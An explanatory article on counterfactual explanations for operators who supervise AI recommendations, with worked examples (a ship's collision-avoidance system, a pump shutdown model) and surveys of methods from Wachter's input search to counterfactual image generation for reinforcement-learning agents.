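# Counterfactual explanations and simulators for human operators of AI systems

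## What an operator needs to know about an AI recommendation

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have happened if something had been different. For an AI system, it can identify a change in the situation that would have led the system to recommend something else, or describe what would have followed from an action that nobody took. Explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI outputs understandable to people, has produced a large literature on these explanations. Simulators, programs that compute how a situation develops under given actions, can help work out the consequences of actions that were not taken.

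Consider a ship's officer who supervises an automatic collision-avoidance system. Two vessels are closing, and the system proposes a turn to starboard. The officer can approve the turn or take control of the ship, which is the choice that Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, put to four experienced mariners. Before choosing, the officer may want to know several things:

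- Why turn to starboard at all, instead of holding the planned route?
- Why not slow down, which is what I would do?
- Would the system still propose the turn if the second vessel were a mile further off?
- What happens if I refuse?

The system recommends turning to starboard because of how its designers weighted the risk of collision, the rules of the road and the drawbacks of a detour. The consequences of refusing that recommendation depend on the sea, the ship and the other vessels, and cannot be determined from the system's reasons alone. For example, a planner might avoid port turns because its designers penalised them heavily, even when a port turn would be safe. An officer who learns this reason understands the planner better but still does not know whether turning to port is dangerous.

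### Operators, recommendations and foils

The officer is an operator, meaning a person who supervises an AI system or makes decisions with its advice, and who can accept, change or reject its recommendations. A recommendation is an action or judgement that the AI proposes.

Operators, or people who may soon become operators, also work in control rooms on land. In *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, Mussi, Metelli and colleagues describe power-grid engineers, who switch connections or shift generation when a line threatens to overload; railway staff, who change a train's speed, path or platform after a disruption; and air-traffic supervisors, who split and merge sectors of airspace as traffic and staffing change. Mussi and colleagues report that grid engineers still have little access to automated assistants. But the engineers already ask what would happen if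 they did something else, and they find out by trying remedies by hand and checking them in a simulation.

They also have a deadline for each decision on the grid. This "last time to decide" is the time by which the remedy must take effect minus the time the remedy needs. If a line will disconnect at 14:30 and the fix takes ten minutes, the engineer must act by 14:20, so an explanation is useful only if they can read it before then.

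A contrastive explanation answers a question of the form "why this rather than that?" The fact is what the AI chose, and the foil is the alternative that someone compares it with. When the officer asks why the system turns to starboard rather than slowing down, the turn is the fact and slowing down is the foil. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a survey of research on explanation in philosophy and psychology, takes the terms "fact" and "foil" from the philosopher Peter Lipton.

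An AI agent that acts repeatedly follows a policy, which is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation. In *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) write a policy as a function π: S → A, from the set of situations S to the set of actions A. A rollout is one run of a simulator forward from a chosen situation. A rollout of the officer's own plan simulates several minutes in which the ship slows down and the other vessels hold their courses, and it shows whether they pass at a safe distance.

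### Two kinds of counterfactual

An input counterfactual is a changed input for which the AI would have recommended something else. For example, if the second vessel had been a mile further away, the system would have recommended keeping to the planned route. An action counterfactual is what would have happened if someone had acted differently in the same situation. For example, if the ship had slowed down, the second vessel would have crossed 200 metres ahead of it. Input counterfactuals can be found by running the AI on altered inputs. Action counterfactuals require some way of predicting how ships move and what the other crews would do.

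Both differ from a foil, which some writers call "the counterfactual case". Miller points out that philosophers of causation use "counterfactual" differently. To test whether C caused E, they imagine a case in which C was missing, whereas a foil is an alternative to E. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) finds that AI researchers also often conflate contrastive and counterfactual explanations. A contrastive explanation describes what distinguishes two outcomes, while a counterfactual explanation, as AI researchers usually use the term, gives a minimal change to the input that leads to a different outcome.

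The distinction blurs when a system has only two possible outputs, because "why refused rather than approved?" and "what would have got it approved?" concern the same pair. It matters when there are many outputs, because an explanation can then address the wrong alternative. Suppose the officer asks why the system does not slow down, and learns that it would have held its course if the second vessel had been a mile further away. That may be true and even interesting, but it does not answer the question, because the officer was asking about slowing down, not holding course.

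Input counterfactuals are also usually less determinate than action counterfactuals. An action counterfactual runs forward in time, as ordinary counterfactuals do: if nobody had struck the match, it would not have lit. A backward counterfactual starts from a different result and asks what would have been different earlier. Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, agrees with the philosopher David Lewis that backward counterfactuals tend to be much less determinate. If Johnson had lost the race, he might have trained less, fallen, or met a faster rival, and the supposition doesn't settle which. The search for an input counterfactual also works backward, from a different recommendation to a situation that would have produced it. Usually a great many situations would, such as the second vessel being further off, slower, or absent, so someone has to choose which to show.

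### The psychological case for counterfactuals

The argument for giving people counterfactuals rests mostly on studies of how people explain events to one another. Lipton observes that the same cause can explain an event to one person and not to another. An Indian farmer may blame a famine on drought, while an official of the World Health Organization blames the government's failure to store food. Both can be right because they are answering different questions. Drought may explain why India has a famine this year rather than in other years, and the lack of stored food may explain why the famine is in India rather than in another country.

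According to Lipton, a contrastive explanation must cite a cause that made the difference between fact and foil, roughly one that was present where the event happened and had no counterpart where it did not. If India and another country both had a drought, the drought cannot explain why only India had a famine. Similarly, "there is a risk of collision" is a poor answer to the officer's question "why turn to starboard rather than slow down?", because the risk is a reason to do either.

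Lipton admits that his account works smoothly only where there are two actual cases to compare, and an operator usually has only one encounter and one manoeuvre. He also remarks that experimenters who compare two similar cases are making do. They would prefer to compare a case with itself in a world where the effect did not occur, but nobody can observe that world. Much of a simulator's appeal to operators is that it can run the same encounter twice with only the action changed, although the operator is then comparing two runs of a model rather than two real encounters.

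Miller drew on more than 250 publications, and his first main finding is that explanations are contrastive: people ask why P (the fact) happened rather than Q (the foil), even when they leave Q unsaid. He sees practical benefits in this for AI. A full causal account of a recommendation may be too long for anyone to take in, but a contrastive explanation needs only the differences between fact and foil. A person who names a foil also shows which part of the system they do not understand. Miller cites user studies by Lim and Dey in which "why not ...?" was a common question, and research on planning software that addressed the officer's question almost word for word, asking why the planner did not do what the user would have done.

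Van Bouwel and Weber, whose work Miller discusses, deny that every why-question has an implicit foil. They argue that curious people often just want to know how a fact fits into the world, and that contrastive questions are typical of people who have been surprised. This objection does little to weaken the case for giving operators contrastive explanations, because an officer who stops to question a proposed turn has presumably expected something else.

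People rarely state the foil, so whoever answers has to guess it. In *Why Someone Asked ‘Why’*, Besch and Gerstenberg studied how people do this. Their 200 participants read 15 short scenes, including some in which a woman named Sally opens a window. One group chose what a questioner meant by "Why did Sally open the window?": why Sally and not Frank, why she opened it instead of leaving it shut, or why she did not turn on the air conditioning. Separate groups judged what could happen next, which alternative was closest to what happened, or what could have happened instead. The first group's choices correlated most strongly with judgements of what could have happened instead (0.82, against 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for what could happen next). People seem to work out the foil in hindsight.

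Besch and Gerstenberg then gave the same tasks to four language models. Among people, judgements of what could have happened instead accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in the choice of foil. The same analysis of each model's own judgements and choices gave 37% for GPT-5.2, the highest of the four, and 3% for Qwen2.5-7B. Newer models may well do better, but a designer should not assume that an AI assistant will correctly identify which alternative the officer has in mind. It is safer to let the officer name it.

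The questions rest on a more basic habit of imagining alternatives to reality. *Counterfactual Thought* (Byrne, 2016), a review of the evidence, describes how people do this spontaneously when they think "if only" or "what if". In 1982, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed a mechanism, the simulation heuristic, in which people judge how likely something is, or how nearly it happened, by how easily they can imagine a scenario that leads to it. In their best-known example, two travellers reach the airport half an hour late. One learns that his flight left on time, the other that his was delayed and left only five minutes ago. Nearly everyone thinks the second traveller is more upset, although both had expected to miss their flights and both did, because it is easier to imagine him catching his.

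Tobias Gerstenberg and colleagues extended the idea to judgements of cause. In their model, people decide whether a collision sent a ball through a gate by simulating where the ball would have gone without the collision. The surer they are that the outcome would have been different, the more readily they call the collision a cause. Miller describes an eye-tracking experiment in which participants' gaze followed the path the ball would have taken if the two balls had not collided. This evidence is unusually direct because it was recorded while people were simulating, instead of by asking them about it afterwards.

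An operator who knows how an outcome could have been avoided may still not know what caused it. Mandel and Lehman (1996) found that people who explain the cause of a car crash tend to name something like a drunk driver, while people who imagine how the crash might not have happened tend to think of the victim taking a different way home.

These findings all describe people explaining events to each other, mostly familiar ones. An officer knows roughly what another officer would have weighed, and anyone can picture a rolling ball. People don't grow up with similar intuitions about a program that ranks trajectories by cost. Miller offers human explanation as a starting point for work on AI, and Byrne (2019) warns in *Counterfactuals in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that some counterfactuals help human comprehension more than others. Researchers have to test whether the habits of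 everyday explanation carry over to AI systems.

Such tests can measure whether people like an explanation, whether it helps them understand the AI, or whether it improves their decisions, and success on one measure does not guarantee success on another. Operators' trust in the AI, which is an attitude, can also differ from how much they actually rely on it. In AIhub's *Counterfactuals in explainable AI* (2023), Ulrike Kuhl of Bielefeld University described an online game about feeding aliens. Players who learned which choice would have given a better result eventually outperformed players who received no explanations. Yet they did not rate the experience more highly, so a questionnaire alone would not have revealed the benefit.

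### Operators and the people whom decisions concern

Much of the literature on counterfactual explanations focuses on people affected by an AI system's decision rather than on its operators. The stock example is a bank customer whose loan application an AI system has rejected. Gajcin and Dusparic define counterfactual explanations as answers to the question: given that the model made decision y for input x, how can x change so that the model outputs y′ instead? They describe these answers as advice that helps non-experts get a different decision next time. They treat experts who use an AI system in their daily work, such as doctors using a diagnostic program, as a separate audience that needs explanations to work well with the system.

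The customer wants a different outcome, so a change the customer cannot make, such as being ten years younger, is useless as advice. The ship's officer needs to know whether the recommendation is right, not how to get a different one, so even a change the officer cannot make, such as moving the second vessel, may be informative. If the proposed turn depends on the second vessel's exact position, and the radar fix on that vessel is doubtful, the officer has a reason to hesitate. Both roles can occur in a single case. When a bank employee reviews the AI's refusals and can overturn them, the employee is an operator and the customer is not.

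A merely persuasive explanation would also affect the two readers differently. Miller observes that if the goal is to win a person's trust, persuading them that a decision is correct could sometimes matter more than conveying its true cause. That would defeat the purpose for operators, who need explanations that help them recognize and reject bad recommendations.

### The oversight duty in EU law

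Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on the output, which the Act calls automation bias.

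The duty does not apply yet. A 2026 amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, *The National Law Review*, July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation. Article 14 does not require counterfactuals or any other particular form of explanation. A provider who relies on counterfactuals to meet the duty would presumably have to show that they help operators interpret the output correctly, which a survey of whether operators like them would not show.

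## The smallest change of input that would alter a recommendation

Many different inputs would alter a recommendation, and researchers usually look for the one closest to the actual input. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) formulated this search mathematically in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, and their formulation became the starting point for a large field. In *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025) put the number of algorithms proposed since then at more than 350.

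Wachter and colleagues wanted an explanation that people affected by a decision could use without knowing how the model works inside. The mathematics does not depend on who reads the result, so an operator can receive the same kind of explanation.

### The objective and the search

A trained model is a function f that turns an input x into an output f(x). Training adjusts the model's internal weights until its outputs fit the data. To find a counterfactual, Wachter and colleagues hold the weights fixed and adjust the input instead. They look for the input x′ that solves

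min over x′, max over λ:  λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the actual input, x′ is a candidate counterfactual, and y′ is the output that the candidate should produce. The squared term measures how far the candidate's output is from y′, and d(x, x′) measures how far the candidate is from x. The number λ sets the weight of the squared term relative to the distance. When λ is small, the candidate with the lowest total stays close to x and barely changes the output. As λ grows, the best candidate becomes one that reaches y′ with as little change to x as possible.

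The search starts from random values of x′, which an optimiser changes in small steps that reduce the total. Wachter and colleagues used ADAM, a standard algorithm for training neural networks, but report that any optimiser able to train the model seems to work equally well. They then raise λ, solve again, and stop once the output is close enough to y′. The search can get stuck at a candidate that no small step improves, so they repeat it from several random starts and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations.

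The choice of d matters a great deal. Wachter and colleagues recommend adding up the changes in all the inputs, after dividing each change by the median absolute deviation (MAD) of that input:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

An input's median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance between its values in a dataset and the median of those values. Because each change is divided by the MAD, an input that varies widely can change a lot while adding little to the total distance. Adding up absolute changes, known as the L1 distance, also tends to produce answers in which most inputs stay the same, whereas squared distances tend to spread small changes over all of them.

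"Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box" shows how the choice of distance measure affects the result, using a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade-point average (GPA) and score on the entrance exam, the LSAT. The network predicted better-than-average results for one student with a GPA of 3.7 and an LSAT score of 48. With plain squared distance, the closest input that would have made the prediction average was a GPA of −1.6 and an LSAT score of 45.9. The GPA was impossible because plain distance treats a grade point and an exam point as equally large, although grades span only a few points. After scaling by standard deviation, the answer became a GPA of 3.5 and an LSAT score of 33.1. With the distance the paper recommends, the GPA stayed at 3.7 and only the LSAT score changed, to 32.4.

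In the same experiment, the counterfactuals computed with the recommended distance changed the race of both black students in the example to white and raised their LSAT scores, so the network's prediction depended on race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the facts on which the output depends.

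### A pump that should perhaps shut down

An example with two inputs is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose a model advises an operator to shut down a pump whenever s is above 0, where

s = 0.1(T − 80) + 0.5(v − 4)

and T is the temperature in °C and v the vibration in mm/s. The readings are T = 86 and v = 5, so s = 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, and the model advises a shutdown. If only the temperature changes, it has to fall to 75 before s reaches 0. If only the vibration changes, it has to fall to 2.8.

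If both temperature and vibration may change, the nearest point on the boundary depends on how the designer compares degrees with millimetres per second. Suppose the designer counts 10 °C and 1 mm/s as one unit each and uses straight-line distance. Then s falls by 1 for each unit of cooling and by 0.5 for each unit of reduced vibration. The shortest way to the boundary changes each input in proportion to its effect on s, so temperature falls by t units and vibration by 0.5t units. This lowers s by 1.25t. Reaching the boundary requires a fall of 1.1, so t = 0.88. The smallest change is therefore a drop of 8.8 °C in temperature and 0.44 mm/s in vibration.

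If the designer counts 5 °C as one unit instead, s falls by 0.5 per unit of either input. The smallest change that alters the recommendation is then 1.1 units in each input, or 5.5 °C and 1.1 mm/s.

| What may change, and how distance is measured | Temperature (°C) | Vibration (mm/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual readings | 86 | 5 |
| Temperature only | 75 | 5 |
| Vibration only | 86 | 2.8 |
| Both, in units of 10 °C and 1 mm/s | 77.2 | 4.56 |
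| Both, in units of 5 °C and 1 mm/s | 80.5 | 3.9 |

All four counterfactuals are correct. But an operator who sees 77.2 °C and 4.56 mm/s will probably conclude that the pump is running hot and that vibration is minor, while one who sees 80.5 °C and 3.9 mm/s may well send someone to look at the bearings. The difference comes only from the designer's choice of units, since the pump and the model are the same in both cases.

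The effect of the choice of units is clearer with the L1 distance, because here the smallest change usually alters just one input. If temperature is measured in units of 10 °C, cooling alone is a change of 1.1 units and reducing vibration alone is a change of 2.2, so the explanation is based on temperature. In units of 2 °C, cooling is a change of 5.5 units, so the explanation is based on vibration. Dividing by the MAD means the designer no longer chooses the units, but the explanation then depends on the data. A log from one summer month and a log from a whole year could give different deviations, and so different explanations.

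In the pump example, raising λ brings the best candidate closer to the boundary. With squared distance in units of 10 °C and 1 mm/s and a target of s = 0, the best candidate at λ = 1 is about 81.1 °C and 4.76 mm/s, where s is 0.49. At λ = 10, s falls to 0.08, and at λ = 100 to 0.009. The model would still advise a shutdown at all three points, so a designer should aim slightly past the boundary or check the result before showing it.

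### Properties that conflict

Researchers judge counterfactuals by several properties. Validity means that the changed input produces the other output. Proximity means that the total change is small, by the designer's chosen distance measure, and sparsity means that few inputs change. Plausibility, which some authors call realism, means that the changed input could occur in reality, unlike a grade average of −1.6. Actionability means that somebody could make the change. Diversity applies to a set of counterfactuals and means that they differ substantially from one another. *Generating robust counterfactual explanations* (Guyomard, Fessant and colleagues, 2023) adds robustness, which in that paper means that a counterfactual stays valid when its own values shift a little.

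No single counterfactual is likely to score well on all of these. In units of 10 °C and 1 mm/s, the closest counterfactual for the pump is 0.98 units away, but it changes both readings. The temperature-only counterfactual is sparser but slightly further away, at 1.1 units. Adding the vibration-only counterfactual would increase diversity, but it is 2.2 units away, and perhaps the pump has never vibrated so little at 86 °C. Robustness conflicts with proximity almost by definition, because the closest counterfactual lies on the boundary. If its temperature were 77.3 °C instead of 77.2 °C, the model would advise a shutdown again.

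In a pilot study, *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) found a notable mismatch between widely used measures of counterfactuals and users' preferences. The paper hypothesizes that people weigh each change by how hard it would be for them personally, and that they prefer round numbers even when these are further from the original input. An operator might well prefer "77 °C and 4.5 mm/s" to "77.2 °C and 4.56 mm/s". The rounded values would also change the recommendation, and they are only slightly further from the actual readings.

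### Ranges instead of single points

An interval counterfactual gives a range for each input instead of a single value. *Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization* (Maragno, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a loan applicant who learns that any salary between $50,000 and $54,200 would have led to approval. With several inputs, every combination of values within the ranges has to produce the other output, so the recipient can choose any of them.

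Their method first finds the closest counterfactual, as a single point, and draws the box around it. It then searches the box for the point where the model most clearly returns to its original output. If there is such a point, the method adds it as a constraint and finds the closest counterfactual that satisfies all the constraints so far. It repeats these steps, moving the box away from the boundary, until no such point remains. Maragno and colleagues prove that for decision trees, collections of trees and common neural networks, this ends after a finite number of steps, within a small tolerance that the designer sets.

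For the pump, suppose the designer wants a box that extends 2 °C and 0.2 mm/s in each direction from its centre. The score s must not exceed 0 at the corner with the highest temperature and vibration. If distance is measured in units of 10 °C and 1 mm/s, the closest such box has its centre at 74.8 °C and 4.44 mm/s. The operator would read that the model would not have advised a shutdown at any temperature from 72.8 to 76.8 °C combined with any vibration from 4.24 to 4.64 mm/s. The centre is 1.25 units from the actual readings, compared with 0.98 for the closest single point, and the centre of a larger box would be further away.

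The box's lower limits are not requirements, because the model would not advise a shutdown at 70 °C and 4 mm/s either. The method guarantees that the model would not advise a shutdown at any point inside the box, but it guarantees nothing about points outside. An operator could easily misread the box and take 72.8 °C for the model's minimum safe temperature.

Computing time can be a problem for operators with a deadline. Maragno and colleagues allowed 1,000 seconds per case on a computer with an Apple M1 Pro processor. They used a diabetes dataset with eight inputs, and boxes spanning a tenth of each input's range. The method took under two seconds on average for a neural network with one layer of 50 neurons, but finished none of the 20 cases in time for a model that combined 100 decision trees by gradient boosting. When time runs out, the method can still return the boxes found so far, which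 are smaller than intended. These may be good enough for a grid engineer who has ten minutes to act, but the designer needs to know beforehand which models are slow.

Somebody also has to choose the size of the box. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) tested both points and intervals on people estimating house prices, and set the width of the intervals at 10% of each input's range. *Local and Regional Counterfactual Rules* (2022) takes another approach, stating a rule as a set of ranges together with the probability that the model gives the desired output for cases within them. Before relying on such a rule, an operator would need to know that it can have exceptions.

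### Inputs that weigh heavily without affecting the decision

The main alternative to counterfactuals is a list of importance weights, which assigns each input a share of the model's score. In *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) argue that these weights can mislead people about decisions, because an input can have a large effect on the score without changing the decision.

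Their argument rests on a small example. A system has three inputs, A₁, A₂ and A₃, each equal to 1. It computes the score

A₁ + A₂ + 10·A₁·A₃ + 10·A₂·A₃

and acts if the score is at least 1. Here the score is 22, so the system acts. A popular method called SHAP calculates weights by adding the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging how much each one raises the score. It gives 6 to A₁, 6 to A₂ and 10 to A₃. Yet A₃ makes no difference to the decision. If A₃ is 0, the score drops to 2 and the system still acts. If A₁ and A₂ are both 0, A₃ has nothing to multiply, and the score is 0 whatever its value.

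Fernández-Loría and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation as a set of inputs that is causal and irreducible. A set is causal if replacing all its values with defaults changes the decision, and irreducible if replacing only some of them does not. In the example, the only such set is A₁ and A₂ together.

If SHAP is used to explain the decision instead of the score, A₃'s weight falls to zero, and A₁ and A₂ get 0.5 each. But a different system, which acts only when A₁ and A₂ are both 1, gets exactly the same weights. In that system, changing either input alone stops the action, whereas in the original system both have to change. An operator who doubts one of the two readings needs to know which case applies, but can't learn this from the weights.

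In the pump example, the answer under the same definition depends on the default values. With defaults of 80 °C and 4 mm/s, replacing either reading alone leaves s above 0, and only replacing both stops the shutdown advice. With a default of 70 °C, replacing the temperature alone is enough. Fernández-Loría and colleagues leave the defaults to developers and experts in the field, so this approach also depends on the designer's choices. Importance weights still have a use that the argument does not address. A₃ raises the score from 2 to 22, and an operator may want to know that if a higher score means a more urgent problem.

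### One decision, many counterfactuals

The table lists four counterfactuals for the pump, but there are infinitely many others, since every point on the line T = 100 − 5v brings s to exactly 0. The designer could show the operator that line because the pump has only two inputs, but nobody could read the equivalent for hundreds of inputs, so somebody has to select which counterfactuals to show. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh note in *Explanation Hacking* (2024) that a single decision by a complex model may have thousands of counterfactuals, some of which give conflicting reasons.

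Sullivan and Kasirzadeh imagine a 65-year-old whose loan application an AI system has rejected. The applicant would have got the loan if they had been five to ten years younger, or if they had had $50,000 less debt and $20,000 more income. Even if age weighed most in the decision, and the difference in age was the smallest change that would have reversed it, a bank that shows only changes the applicant can make will show the counterfactual about debt and income. That counterfactual is true and may be useful, but it hides the main reason for the refusal. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh compare this to a landlord whose building burned because it broke the fire regulations, and who tells the tenants that the fire would not have spread if they had lined their walls with fountains.

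Wachter and colleagues anticipated that one counterfactual might be too narrow, and proposed showing several diverse ones. This helps, but it does not settle who picks them or how many a busy operator can read. An operator's employer can at least switch off the filter for actionability. A bank employee reviewing the refusal would then see the age counterfactual, and could ask whether the bank wants to refuse people because of their age and whether it is allowed to.

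### Counterfactuals and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered very slightly, often too little for a person to see, so that a model gives a different output. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that the same techniques find both adversarial examples and counterfactuals. They call the definition used by DeepFool, a well-known attack on image classifiers, "a counterfactual by a different name".

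Adversarial images are a problem for anyone who offers the closest counterfactual as an explanation. If imperceptible changes to a few hundred pixels alter the label, the operator learns nothing about which features of the scene mattered. Wachter and colleagues reply that the standard attacks use unsuitable distances, which favour tiny changes to many inputs, and that a counterfactual must come from a possible world as well as a close one. They suspect that adversarial images lie just outside the space of real images, but concede that researchers would have to learn to characterise that space before counterfactuals could reliably explain decisions about images.

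The reply is more convincing for a pump with two sensors than for a camera. Even for a camera, though, an adversarial example shows something true about the model. An operator who learns that an imperceptible change would reverse a recommendation has a reason to distrust that recommendation, even without learning why the model made it.

### Changes that are impossible or useless

Most methods treat inputs as independent, so they can combine changes that never occur together. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh mention medical advice to gain weight while lowering one's body mass index. *Show Me How* (Bhattacharya, Vanherwegen and Verbert, 2025) describes how an algorithm might recommend that an overweight young patient exercise less to reduce the risk of diabetes. The paper suggests letting the algorithm change only inputs that a person can act on, and checking its results against custom rules. Such rules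 should stop the advice about exercise, but they catch only absurd results that someone anticipated.

Wachter and colleagues defend treating inputs as independent by arguing that people can use counterfactuals to check the data for errors, and that errors in different inputs are often independent. This is a good argument for the pump, because a vibration sensor can read too high while the thermometer works perfectly, and it helps the operator to know that the advice would change if the true vibration were 2.8 mm/s. But it is a poor argument if the operator wants to know what to do, because cooling a real pump may also change its vibration.

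A change of input can also alter the recommendation without fixing the underlying problem. Packing ice around the temperature sensor until it reads 75 °C would end the shutdown advice but would not improve the pump's condition. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh report that Karimi and colleagues therefore distinguish explanations of how a model's output depends on its inputs from recommendations about what to do, which also require causal knowledge of how the inputs relate to the world. An input counterfactual alone provides only an explanation of the model's output.

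Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan also pointed out that the best course of action for a person often depends on circumstances missing from the data, a problem that Upadhyay and colleagues set out to test. Someone who can't work extra shifts because of childcare may receive a counterfactual that recommends earning $10,000 more, and not learn that using less of their credit limit would also have worked.

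In three experiments by Upadhyay and colleagues, participants acted as career counsellors for students whose internship applications an algorithm had rejected. They read a rejection letter with an explanation, then chose courses for the student to take before reapplying, with the goal of getting the student accepted in as few semesters as possible. The algorithm had no information about the course timetable, which sometimes fitted the explanation's suggestions and sometimes made them slow to carry out.

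The first experiment compared counterfactuals with reason codes, which simply list the features that affected the decision most. Students were accepted at similar rates with both, but when the timetable clashed with the suggestions, participants with counterfactuals got their students accepted later. In the second experiment, adding the size of each feature's influence to the list brought no significant improvement. In the third, participants who saw two counterfactuals got more students accepted than those with reason codes, but again took longer when the timetable clashed. Yet participants liked reason codes least in every experiment, so their preferences would have been a poor guide to which explanation worked.

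Participants' own accounts suggest why. With counterfactuals, most concentrated on getting the student accepted and gave less thought to speed, whereas with lists of features they more often weighed both. A specific suggestion seems to have drawn their attention away from information the algorithm did not have.

These participants were helping someone reverse a decision, and Upadhyay and colleagues stress that this differs from making a decision with an AI's advice. An employer can also show its operators far more of a model than a bank will show its customers. But organisations often keep an operator involved because they know things the model does not, such as that a technician replaced the pump's vibration sensor this morning. Even a precise, correct counterfactual could lead to a worse decision if it makes the operator less likely to use such knowledge.

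## Counterfactuals for an AI that acts step by step

The pump model turns one set of readings into one piece of advice, and then its work is done. An agent that steers a ship or drives a car makes a long series of decisions, and each one changes the situation in which it makes the next. Engineers often train such agents by reinforcement learning. The agent tries out actions, usually in a simulated environment, and receives a number called a reward after each one. Training adjusts its policy to increase the return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come:

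G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, a reward that arrives 100 steps later still counts for about 37% of its value. An action can therefore be the best because of a reward that arrives much later. In most recent agents the policy is a neural network, so nobody can look up why it picks an action.

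### What a changed input leaves out

In their survey, Gajcin and Dusparic describe an agent in a small grid that has to pick up a key and open the lock of the same colour. A user asks why the agent moved right. The agent may have picked up the blue key several steps ago, may be heading for a blue lock on the far side of the grid, or may prefer a quick route across ice, where it risks a large penalty, to a slower and safer one. An input counterfactual might be that the agent would have moved up if there had been a wall on its right, which could be true but includes none of these reasons.

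The survey therefore proposes counterfactuals that change something else, such as the agent's goal or the priority it gives to speed over safety. For example, a passenger who wonders why a self-driving taxi is taking a long route could be told that it would have taken the short one if its goal had been to deliver this passenger instead of collecting another. Such an explanation is useful, but it requires an agent with separate goals that someone can switch, and many agents have only a policy trained on a single reward.

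Another problem is that the changed situation may have been impossible. *ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) gives the example of a car that crashes into the vehicle ahead. The car would have avoided the crash in either the left or the right lane, but another vehicle was blocking the left lane, so only the right lane was an option. Someone who sees only the moment of the crash cannot tell which lane the car could have reached. An impossible situation can still show an operator what the agent responds to, but not what the agent should have done a few moments earlier.

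### Drawing a situation in which the agent acts differently

The first methods for these agents kept to input counterfactuals and tried to make them work for pictures. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, worked with Atari video games, where the agent's input is the screen. Given a frame in which the agent moves left, say, their method draws a similar frame in which it should move right. It works as follows:

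1. Olson and colleagues split the agent's trained network in two. The first part turns the screen into 256 numbers, and the last layer turns these into a probability for each action.
2. They train an encoder that compresses the screen into 16 numbers. A second network, the discriminator, tries to predict the agent's action probabilities from those 16 numbers, and the encoder's loss rewards it for leaving the discriminator as uncertain as possible.
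3. They train a generator to redraw the screen from the 16 numbers and the action probabilities together. The 16 numbers now carry little information about the action, so the generator has to use the probabilities to draw whatever is related to it.
4. To explain a frame, they search for an internal state of the agent that is close to the actual one but makes the other action likely. They pass the resulting probabilities to the generator, along with the frame's original 16 numbers, and the generator draws the counterfactual.

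The search in the last step minimises

‖z − z₀‖² + log(1 − p(a′ | z))

where z₀ is the agent's actual internal state, z is the candidate, and p(a′ | z) is the probability of the other action, a′. The first term rewards closeness and the second rewards a high probability of a′, much like the two terms that Wachter and colleagues used. Most arbitrary combinations of 256 numbers correspond to no real screen, so the search runs in a compressed version of that space, which another network has learned from the agent's play.

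The pictures were fairly convincing. On a scale from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real), 30 people gave them 4.00 on average, compared with 4.97 for real frames and 1.93 for pictures from a simplified version of the method.

Olson and colleagues then tested whether the pictures could help people find a fault. They trained two agents to play Space Invaders, in which a ship at the bottom of the screen shoots at descending aliens. For one agent, they masked the part of the screen that shows its ship, and trained it for longer until it scored about as well as the normal agent. Sixty people without expertise in machine learning played the game, watched a video of each agent, and said which one they thought was malfunctioning. They then studied ten explanations per agent, noted which objects the agent seemed to pay attention to in each, and answered the question again after seeing a chart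 of their notes.

Of the 30 participants who saw generated pictures, 17 (57%) picked the faulty agent after the video and 27 (90%) after the explanations. None identified the fault itself after the video, and 60% did after the explanations. The other 30 participants saw real frames, which a program had found by searching 25 million recorded frames for the closest one in which the agent acted differently. In this group, correct answers fell from 19 (63%) to 14 (47%), a drop that could be due to chance. The closest recorded frame often differed from the original in many ways at once, with aliens missing or a new round just starting.

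The second group also had a second try and did not improve, so practice alone probably doesn't explain the first group's gain. But the researchers tuned the generator separately for the faulty agent so that its pictures would show visible changes, and an engineer who doesn't yet know which agent is faulty could not do that.

### Pictures that really change the action

This training doesn't check whether the agent would take the other action if it saw the finished picture. Huber, Demmler and colleagues, including Olson, ran that check in *GANterfactual-RL* (2023). Only 17% and 18% of the pictures from Olson's method produced the intended action for the two Space Invaders agents, and 20% to 28% did for three Pacman agents. The test gave the agent four copies of each picture instead of four successive frames, so the lack of movement may explain some of the failures.

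Their own method treats the problem as translation between groups of pictures. They sort recorded frames by the action the agent took in them, and train a generator to turn a frame from one group into a frame that belongs to another. The generator's loss has three parts:

L = L_adv + λ₁·L_cls + λ₂·L_rec

The first part of the loss is low when a discriminator network classifies the generated frame as real. The second is low when the discriminator, which also learns to predict the agent's action from a frame, predicts the intended action. For the third, the generator translates the generated frame back into the original group, and this part is low when the result matches the original frame. This discourages changes unrelated to the action.

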